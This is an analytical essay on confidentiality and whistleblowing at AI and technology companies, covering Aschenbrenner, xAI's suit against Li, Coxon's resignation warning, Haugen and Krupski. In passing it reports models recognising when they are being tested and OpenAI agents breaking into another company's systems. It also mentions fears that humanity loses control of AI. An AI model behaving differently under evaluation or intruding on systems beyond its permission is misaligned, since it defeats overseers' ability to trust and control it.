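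Companies keep other facts secret mainly to avoid embarrassment. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. They kept it internal because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

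The stolen designs may well have been trade secrets, but the fact that the break-in happened probably wasn't one. The statutory definition, which *Analysis of the Act* quotes in full, requires that the information be valuable because it is unknown to someone "who can obtain economic value from the disclosure or use" of it. A rival can't build a better model by learning that OpenAI was hacked. A company could argue that the news has economic value because a rival might use it to win over nervous customers, but that would make nearly every corporate scandal a trade secret, which seems a good reason to reject the argument.

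A contract need not contain any such test, so an employee who revealed the break-in might have broken hers without revealing a trade secret. The same is probably true of the shortened safety test, although the company has a slightly better argument that this was a trade secret, because a rival might find it useful to know how little testing its competitor does before a launch.

### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a legitimate secret?

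One view is that a company's broken safety promise can't count as confidential information. A company has a fair claim to keep its inventions and discoveries secret, because competitors could otherwise take the results for free, and companies would have less reason to do the work. That reasoning doesn't apply to a broken safety promise, where secrecy only protects the company from the consequences.

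The June 2024 open letter on the right to warn about AI, reproduced in full in the blogger Zvi's post *OpenAI #8*, asks companies to let staff raise concerns about risk in public as long as they protect trade secrets. It also asks companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share "risk-related confidential information" after other processes have failed. On this view, confidential information about risk does not always have to stay secret, though the signatories accept that nobody should release more of it than necessary.

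Joshua Achiam of OpenAI gave the opposite answer in a reply to the signatories, quoted in the same post. He wrote that disclosing a leading lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. In his view, the labs had let their staff worry about AI in public, and even supported it, on the understanding that sharing confidential information was the one red line.

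Two further points support Achiam's side. The report that proves the test was cut short may also explain how to get dangerous instructions out of the model. The employee may also be mistaken about the wrongdoing. The test may have taken one week because the company ran it on ten times as many computers, in which case she has revealed a real secret but no wrongdoing.

These are good reasons to protect the test methods and to check the facts before speaking, but weaker reasons for never telling the public that the test was cut, because she can usually state that fact without publishing the report. A company can also be entitled to keep a secret from some people but not from others. For example, US law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to officials to report a suspected crime. Zvi thought the letter's demand about confidential information was "asking a lot". He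 suggested that people should break some rules only in an extreme case, and then accept the consequences.

Achiam's red line also works only if employees can tell which information is confidential. They often can't tell with a statement like "testing is rushed", and OpenAI and one of its researchers have disagreed about whether a line in a planning document was confidential.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

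OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, citing one unnamed source. Most of the public detail comes from Aschenbrenner, who gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June.

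He said that in 2023 he wrote a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said he first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still contained a link to internal slides, but the researchers could not open it. He said that sharing safety ideas in this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI.

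Aschenbrenner said that when he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it cited one line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and the lack of any timelines for preparedness. He didn't think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also notes that the company had publicly said it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, in four years. OpenAI set that goal in 2023, which put the target in 2027, so the three researchers learned little from the dates that they couldn't have worked out.

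This defence is good but incomplete. Aiming to solve a research problem in four years is not quite the same as planning for AGI to arrive by then. The defence also covers only the dates. The words about the missing timelines seem to describe something OpenAI had failed to do, and Aschenbrenner did not tell Patel that this was public. Those words belong near "testing is rushed" on the scale above.

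His claim about normal practice may matter more than the dates. If staff regularly sent such documents to outside researchers, and managers knew and did not object, he could argue that he had permission. OpenAI would also find it harder to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret.

Aschenbrenner believes that the document was not the main reason for his dismissal. He had also written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and methods, and he sent it to some board members after a major security incident. He said that the human-resources department gave him an official warning for this, and that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned again. If his account is right, the decisive reason for his dismissal was a memo to OpenAI's own board, which disclosed nothing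 to outsiders.

OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. She did not say in her statement what was confidential in the document, and OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment. Zvi concluded that the accusation of leaking was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, but warned that it was only one side of the story. Outsiders can't tell whether Aschenbrenner breached his contract without seeing both the contract and the document.

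*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into* (Goldman, 2025) reports a separate allegation that surfaced later. Several researchers told Goldman that, at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard it, but both Wang and Aschenbrenner deny that it happened. Goldman reports that the alleged disclosure played no part in Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If it did happen, it would be a clearer case of revealing confidential information than the document, because a competitor could use the number to estimate how large a model OpenAI could train.

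Aschenbrenner seems to have had these distinctions in mind when he published a long essay on the future of AI two months after his dismissal. *Former OpenAI researcher shares the next 10 years of AI* quotes him as writing that the essay drew on "publicly available information, my own ideas, general field knowledge, or SF gossip". The gossip differs from the other sources because a San Francisco rumour may well begin with someone else's breach of confidence.

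### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Li's case concerns the alleged theft of trade secrets, not whistleblowing. He joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to all of its technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*. xAI alleges that he uploaded its proprietary data to his personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, intending to take its secrets to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that he had just sold about $7 million of xAI shares. According to the company, he later admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

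If the allegations are true, there is little doubt that what he took was confidential. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes it as xAI's "entire code base", which a direct competitor could use. Aschenbrenner says he sent three researchers one document, with the sensitive parts removed, to get their comments. These differences matter a great deal morally, but they matter less under a typical confidentiality agreement, which forbids passing on confidential information whatever the motive. Aschenbrenner's best legal defence would therefore be that his document contained nothing confidential or that he had permission to share it.

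On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order against Li. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from using or disclosing anything his agreement defined as confidential, and required him to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information. The order therefore temporarily restricted his use of his general skills at a rival, as well as his use of xAI's secrets. His lawyer had accepted that Lin would issue an order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself, since he also faced a criminal investigation.

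OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. The claims against Li were still allegations when Beck Reed Riden discussed them after a ruling in February 2026. In that ruling, Judge Lin dismissed a separate suit by xAI against OpenAI because xAI had described what its former employees did before joining OpenAI, but not anything OpenAI did. The restraining order had weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, since Li never started work there and the court therefore had no reason to infer that OpenAI had used his files.

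xAI amended its complaint, and in June 2026 Lin ruled for OpenAI again. She wrote that otherwise employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief in August it argued that Lin had misapplied federal trade-secret law and had improperly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees, as MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports.

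## Criticism in public without disclosing secrets

OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking, and xAI accused Xuechen Li of theft. Jacob Coxon drew far more attention than either with a warning that was almost entirely opinion.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who is 27, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses people at nearly everything and does the research to make itself more capable.

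*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher had different complaints about OpenAI and Anthropic. He said OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his proposed remedy, which might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

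In one post that came closer to inside information, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers, whom he did not name, choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear.

The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, MPR News, 2026). By paddo's count, the first post had 169 million views as of 13 September, 28 times as many as the best-known earlier resignation from an AI company. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert attributes much of this attention to timing. He argues that people had been giving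 such warnings for years, but that the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent successes in mathematics had made the public more willing to listen.

Coxon told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His statement that neither company is acting responsibly is hard to reconcile with his not having seen such compromises, unless he thinks that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, as his posts suggest.

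Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. However, paddo points out that Amodei's own plan for slowing down did not include halting training.

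The effect in Washington was quick but didn't last. On 10 September the news site Semafor reported that three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill and that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Its sources thought the senators might introduce the bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Senator Ted Cruz said that a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. Coxon's resignation was not the only reason for the attempt, since OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a safety law that same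 week and senators were already asking about the Hugging Face attack.

### The testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He came voluntarily, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. The council had subpoenaed the two other former researchers who testified, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI. "On the current path," Coxon said, it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and the result could be extinction. This went further than the September post about what people building AI believe, because he gave his own estimate.

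He also described how people work inside the companies. He called his last work at Anthropic an effort to "automate" himself, according to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026). He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore".

Most of this was already public. AI companies advertise how much of their code AI writes, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. But the remark about checking describes a habit that outsiders can't observe, and if it is true, it may be a safety failure. On the scale from "the company is reckless" to the internal report, the remark belongs near "testing is rushed", because Coxon gave no figure or date and didn't name the team or company he meant.

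The press reports of his testimony don't appear to contain any other non-public facts. The hearing lasted ten hours, and the full transcript is searchable in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

Turner was much more specific. He said he had tried to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon by sending 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed while the executives were still reviewing them. Google can confirm or deny each part of that account, which it cannot do with a forecast about humanity. But Stan (2026) notes in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that Turner had already told the story in an essay in July, so even his account was not new to the public by October.

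### Doubts about Coxon

Critics first asked how much he could have seen at Anthropic, and some doubted that he was there for even four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that he could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for ten weeks at most. If that is right, his first shares were nearly four months or more from vesting, instead of two. He also worked on pretraining, not on safety. A short stay is a good reason to discount what he says about Anthropic's culture, but a weaker reason to discount what he says about OpenAI, where he had spent most of the three years.

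Others asked whether Coxon's fears came from his work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, writes that Coxon had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, before he joined either company. Many people in the movement regard AI as a threat to human survival. Goertzel says that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that funds much of the movement, but concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". He accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

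If Coxon already expected a disaster in 2022, his resignation gives outsiders weaker evidence of what he saw at the companies. The resignation of a researcher who joined as a sceptic and left frightened would be better evidence. A kinder reading also fits these facts, in which Coxon was already worried, went to look for himself and found nothing to ease the worry.

Coxon also planned the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance, and considers this normal. On 24 September, the publication Pirate Wires made a more serious allegation in a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a web forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires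 said that a public-relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. If this is true, he misled people about who was helping him, which gives them some reason to trust his other uncheckable statements less, but no reason to doubt Hubinger's.

### Whether "whistleblower" fits

News outlets disagreed about what to call Coxon. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) called him "the whistleblower who sounded the alarm", and Axios had in effect called him a whistleblower two days earlier. Before the council hearing, Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, listed him among the "high-profile whistleblowers", and BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'* also called the witnesses whistleblowers. The Associated Press was more careful, calling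 him a researcher in September and using the word "insiders" in its report on the hearing, ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

The table applies the conditions from the scholarly definitions to what he said in September and October.

| Condition | Does Coxon meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insider status | Yes | He worked at both companies, and former employees usually count. |
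| Non-public information | Barely | He mentioned the private fears of unnamed executives and, later, careless checking of code. |
| Wrongdoing | Doubtful | He accused both companies of irresponsibility but had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. |
| Recipient able to act | Yes | He addressed the public and then a council that was considering laws. |
| Intent | Yes | He wanted people to do something about the danger. |
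| Lack of authorisation | Unclear | Nobody is known to have given him permission, but he may not have needed any to state an opinion. |

Coxon would not meet Jubb's definition, which requires confidential information, or Bok's, which requires an accusation against particular people, because he accused whole companies. Near and Miceli's definition is easier to satisfy. Coxon wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", so he seems to think that no company has the right to do what his employers were doing. Their wrongdoing condition therefore can't separate a whistleblower from a critic when the employee holds a view like his.

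One reason to call Coxon a whistleblower is that he did several things people admire whistleblowers for. He knew the companies from inside, gave up money and warned the public under his own name. Menin used the word in this broad sense when she said that "whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". Her bill uses a narrower sense. It would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that follow a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon would have received nothing under the bill for his September posts, because he reported no violation.

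paddo argues that Hubinger's reply "turned a resignation into a disclosure". There is something to this, because Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan to align superintelligence, and he is one of the few people who would know. Yet he was a serving manager describing his own field in public, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* is right to say that this was "not a leak". "Public critic" describes Coxon better than "whistleblower" does. The remark about unchecked code is the one thing that might have changed this, if he had backed it with evidence.

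### Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Gebru

Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI until May 2024. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which was an opinion. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he also revealed he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a small fact that reporters could use because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. The following week, Fortune cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had never kept that promise. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic.

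Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with an open letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. The remark about values hints at something that happened at work, but he described no decision that anyone could investigate. The letter got about a million views, but it doesn't seem to have changed anything at Anthropic.

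Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month, after two years as a researcher there, and explained why in an essay in the New York Times. She had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT and saw "a potential for manipulating users", as quoted by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements and began testing them that week, so the main fact was public. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages, and that a company that sells advertising would be tempted to exploit what they said. Readers could judge that argument without knowing whether she had seen anything secret.

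Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, had a dispute with the company in 2020 over a research paper. The paper argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and can mislead people who mistake their output for understanding. These were judgements about published research, and the new information was Gebru's account of what happened inside Google. She said managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored too much relevant research.

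More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. It would probably have had fewer readers if Google had let her publish it. Of the four, Gebru revealed the most about her employer, but she described how it had treated her and her research, and the paper disclosed no secrets.

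### What an insider's opinion is worth

Inside access helps more with some subjects than with others. Coxon told Mills that models knowing when someone is testing them is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Someone who works with unreleased models every day is well placed to report that, but much less well placed to judge whether humanity will survive until 2030, which also depends on governments, rival companies and technology that doesn't exist yet. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro similarly argues that someone who predicts dangerous capabilities by 2030 still needs separate arguments that anyone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will then kill everybody.

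Expertise also matters, but some people outside the companies have it too. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is not far from that. Either the insiders' secrets don't make the danger look much worse, or outsiders had already guessed well. Either way, a reader who knew the survey should not have been very surprised by Hubinger's figure. Lambert, who is also an expert, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and worries more about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

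Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, which is evidence of his sincerity. It is hard to say how large a sacrifice this was, because nobody has published the shares' value, and he gained a large audience just as he was leaving for a career in public communication about AI. His criticism of OpenAI while he owned part of it may be better evidence.

Even a sincere resignation may say little about a company if many people had the opportunity to resign. Suppose the leading developers employ 3,000 researchers, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning with a public warning even if the companies are careful. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is

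1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the companies are reckless and each researcher's chance of resigning is three times as high, the chance of at least one resignation in a year rises to 99.99%. Seeing at least one is therefore almost equally likely whether the companies are careful or reckless, and should hardly change anyone's mind. The number of resignations is stronger evidence. Careful companies would see about three a year and reckless ones about nine, and a year with exactly nine is roughly 49 times as likely if the companies are reckless. These figures are invented, and they assume that people decide independently, which is probably false after a resignation with 169 million views.

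The same difficulty affects agreement among colleagues. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all say that Coxon is largely right, but if they hold that view for the same reason, their agreement provides little more evidence than one person's opinion. Many colleagues read the same authors before they joined, and people who think AI could end the world are more likely to want to work on preventing it. Lambert says that staff at the leading companies, and at Anthropic especially, operate with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, though he may be exaggerating.

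Their agreement is stronger evidence about what people at Anthropic think. Coxon claimed that his colleagues were afraid, and two of them confirmed it under their own names while still employed there. It also matters whether a statement goes against the company's interests. Some people suspected that the whole episode was marketing, since calling a product dangerously powerful can make it sound impressive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That suspicion is somewhat plausible for "AI could kill us all", but much less so for "we do not yet have a plan", which is unlikely to attract investors.

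Outsiders can't check which executives sound calm in the press and frightened in private, or whether concern rises with seniority. But an independent body could test Marks's claim with an anonymous survey of staff, if the companies allowed one.

### Newton's objection

The technology journalist Casey Newton had complained about this problem two years earlier, when the open letter on the right to warn appeared in June 2024. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he asked why the signatories offered so few details. He found only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, about a product that Microsoft had supposedly released without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. He thought the letter would reassure people who already feared AI but strike others as another warning without compelling evidence.

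Newton also gave the counterargument that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more, so the lack of detail might show only that the agreements worked. On this view, it is unfair to fault the signatories for leaving out details they were forbidden to disclose.

The reply has some merit, but someone with nothing to tell could give it too, and a reader who hears "I can't say more" can't tell the difference. It also doesn't fit every critic. Coxon said that he had not seen any safety failures at Anthropic; he never said that a contract stopped him from describing them.

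The reply does not address Newton's second complaint, that such letters have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". No confidentiality agreement prevents an engineer from explaining which tests a company ought to run before a release, or which results should stop the release. Newton preferred the 165-page essay that Aschenbrenner published the same day, which set out a detailed argument and, by its author's account, used no secrets from OpenAI. Hitzig's later essay on advertising did much the same in a few pages.

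One part of his article is now dated. In 2024 he could write that the harms of language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", and a warning about machines escaping control had few events to support it. By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so Coxon could cite widely reported events and needed no inside information.

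## Disclosure with inside evidence: cases from technology companies

Casey Newton complained that the signatories of the 2024 open letter gave readers almost nothing to check. Frances Haugen, by contrast, disclosed tens of thousands of internal Facebook documents. Most of the well-known cases involving inside evidence come from social media and car companies, which have been under public scrutiny for longer than AI companies.

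### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and worked on political misinformation, then counter-espionage. She secretly copied the documents before she left in May 2021, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. Her lawyers used them in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, and gave them to Congress. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September, and Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October. Seventeen news organisations, including CBS News, later reviewed redacted copies of the documents Congress had received.

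Frances Haugen's lawyers alleged that Facebook had misled its investors. This was a narrower charge than harming teenagers, and it isn't obviously illegal to run a service that makes some of them unhappy. One of the lawyers, John Tye, said that a company with publicly traded shares may not lie to investors or withhold material information from them. Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3* explains that all eight original complaints make this charge and compare Facebook's public statements with its internal research. For example, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that he did not believe his platform harmed children, but Facebook's own researchers had found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said it made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, and 17% said it made eating disorders worse. Zakrzewski (2022) reported in *Frances Haugen's lawyers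 accuse Facebook of misleading investors* that two more complaints followed in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and covid-19.

Facebook responded partly by questioning what Haugen could know. Gordon and Ortutay (2021) reported that after she testified to a Senate subcommittee, the company said she had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. Critics raised a similar objection about Jacob Coxon's short time at Anthropic, which was reasonable because listeners had only his word. The objection is much weaker against Haugen's documents, because her seniority didn't affect how accurately she could copy them.

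The objection is stronger against Haugen's conclusions about motive. In her *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told the senators that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but would not do so because they put profits first. The research shows what Facebook's staff had found but not why executives rejected a particular change, and Haugen was not present when they did.

Facebook also disputed what the documents meant. One internal study estimated that the company took action against about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, answered that the prevalence of hate speech was only 0.05%, meaning that it made up about 5 in every 10,000 views of content. These figures don't contradict each other, because a company could miss nearly all hate speech and still report a low prevalence if hateful posts were rare or few people saw them. Haugen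 complained that Facebook "picks metrics that are in its own benefit", which seems fair here, but a critic who quotes only the 2% is also choosing the figure that suits their case.

The argument about Instagram was similar. Facebook said that on 11 of 12 problems its researchers had asked about, girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better rather than worse. That is compatible with 17% saying it made eating disorders worse. The researchers had also asked girls what they thought Instagram did to them, rather than measuring its effect. The documents shifted the argument from whether Facebook had any evidence of harm to what that evidence meant, but they didn't settle how much harm Instagram does.

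The SEC would not say whether it was investigating. AIWI probably overstates Haugen's influence when it credits her testimony with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before the public had heard of her. She asked senators to give independent researchers full access to Facebook's data. The European law gives approved researchers some access, but the Commission's first draft already contained that provision. She may well have made both laws easier to pass.

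### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

In March 2019 Lukasz Krupski, a service technician for Tesla in Norway, put out a fire at a delivery site and badly burned his hands. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, emailed to congratulate him and invited further suggestions. Krupski replied that the service area had flammable items and no fire extinguishers. According to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*, he found monitoring software on his work laptop within weeks, his manager told him his emails to Musk had caused trouble, and the company moved him to a less visible job.

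In late 2021 he discovered that he could read almost anything in Tesla's systems. He said he had only typed search terms into an internal website, according to Oman Observer's *Man vs. Musk* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times interview. He found employees' personal data, including Musk's, and invoices for investigating staff whom Tesla considered "insider threats". He also found years of complaints from customers whose cars had accelerated or braked unexpectedly, some while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. In November he reported his findings to the SEC and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla dismissed him the next month.

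In 2022 Krupski gave the files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. InsideEVs' *Tesla Sues Two Ex-Employees For Data Breach That Affected 75,000* puts the leak at 100 gigabytes. It contained about 2,400 complaints of unexpected acceleration and 1,500 of unexpected braking, made between 2015 and March 2022. Handelsblatt's reporters contacted customers named in the files, who confirmed their complaints and said Tesla had not answered them adequately. If Krupski had only said from memory that Tesla received many complaints about sudden acceleration, the reporters would not have had the names of customers who could confirm it.

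A customer's complaint about a fault does not prove that the car had one. In May 2023 a Tesla taxi in Bergen crashed into an outdoor seating area and then a kiosk. The driver said it had accelerated by itself and the brakes had failed. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla*, a Norwegian court found that the technical data did not support his account. The data came from Tesla, though, and Krupski thought the investigators had trusted it too much.

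The files also contained much information unrelated to safety. Tesla notified 75,735 people affected by the leak and blamed it on two former employees (Insurance Journal, 2023). Some of the files listed Social Security numbers, although Tesla said it had no evidence that anyone had misused them. The data protection office in Brandenburg, where Tesla has a factory, called the leak "massive", according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Watchdog Probes Alleged Tesla Data Breach* (2023).

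Krupski's defence is that he was also exposing Tesla's poor protection of this data, which the Dutch privacy regulator did investigate. But a few examples would have been enough to show that a technician could read his colleagues' Social Security numbers, and passing on thousands of them exposed the same people again.

Krupski also shared the data with Aaron Greenspan, a Tesla critic and short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls). Greenspan said he began to close out his bets against Tesla soon after Krupski contacted him, and that he urged Krupski to give the Autopilot material to NHTSA. If that is right, he helped the information reach a body that could act on it. Even so, a company can more easily question a whistleblower's motives if one of the people he told could profit from the bad news.

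In May 2023, Tesla won an injunction in Norway that stopped Krupski from sharing the data with anyone, including regulators. On 1 June, police searched his home and took nearly all his electronic devices. Tesla called him a "disgruntled former employee", according to Carscoops.

Two separate disputes followed, the first over the injunction. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024) reports that Buskerud District Court lifted it on 12 July 2024. The court found that Krupski had tried to report internally without success, that Tesla's lack of openness had made it necessary to report outside the company, and that the ban violated his freedom of expression. His lawyer, Kyrre Eggen, said this applied even though nobody had authorised Krupski to access the data. In December 2025 an appeal court upheld Tesla's duty to pay his costs and ordered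 it to delete what it had gathered in the search. On 27 March 2026 Norway's Supreme Court refused to hear Tesla's appeal, according to Krupski in *Support Truth and Justice*, his fundraising page for the case.

The second dispute was about how Tesla had treated Krupski. In December 2024 a court found that the company had unlawfully retaliated against him, and awarded him 150,000 kroner (about £10,000) in damages and nearly 2 million kroner for legal costs. He had asked for €250,000. The Borgarting Court of Appeal scheduled the main hearing on compensation for 15 April 2026, and Krupski's page gives no result. He writes there that he is unemployed and deeply in debt, despite his victories.

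In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles over Autopilot, and AIWI says his reports contributed. They may have, since he says NHTSA interviewed him several times. However, the agency had opened its investigation in August 2021, three months before he first wrote to it, so he probably strengthened a case already under way.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was head of security at Twitter until the company dismissed him in January 2022. In July he filed a complaint with the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He attached internal reports and alleged that Twitter had misled regulators about its security. He said that Twitter had breached its 2011 settlement with the FTC by giving about half its staff wide access to sensitive systems.

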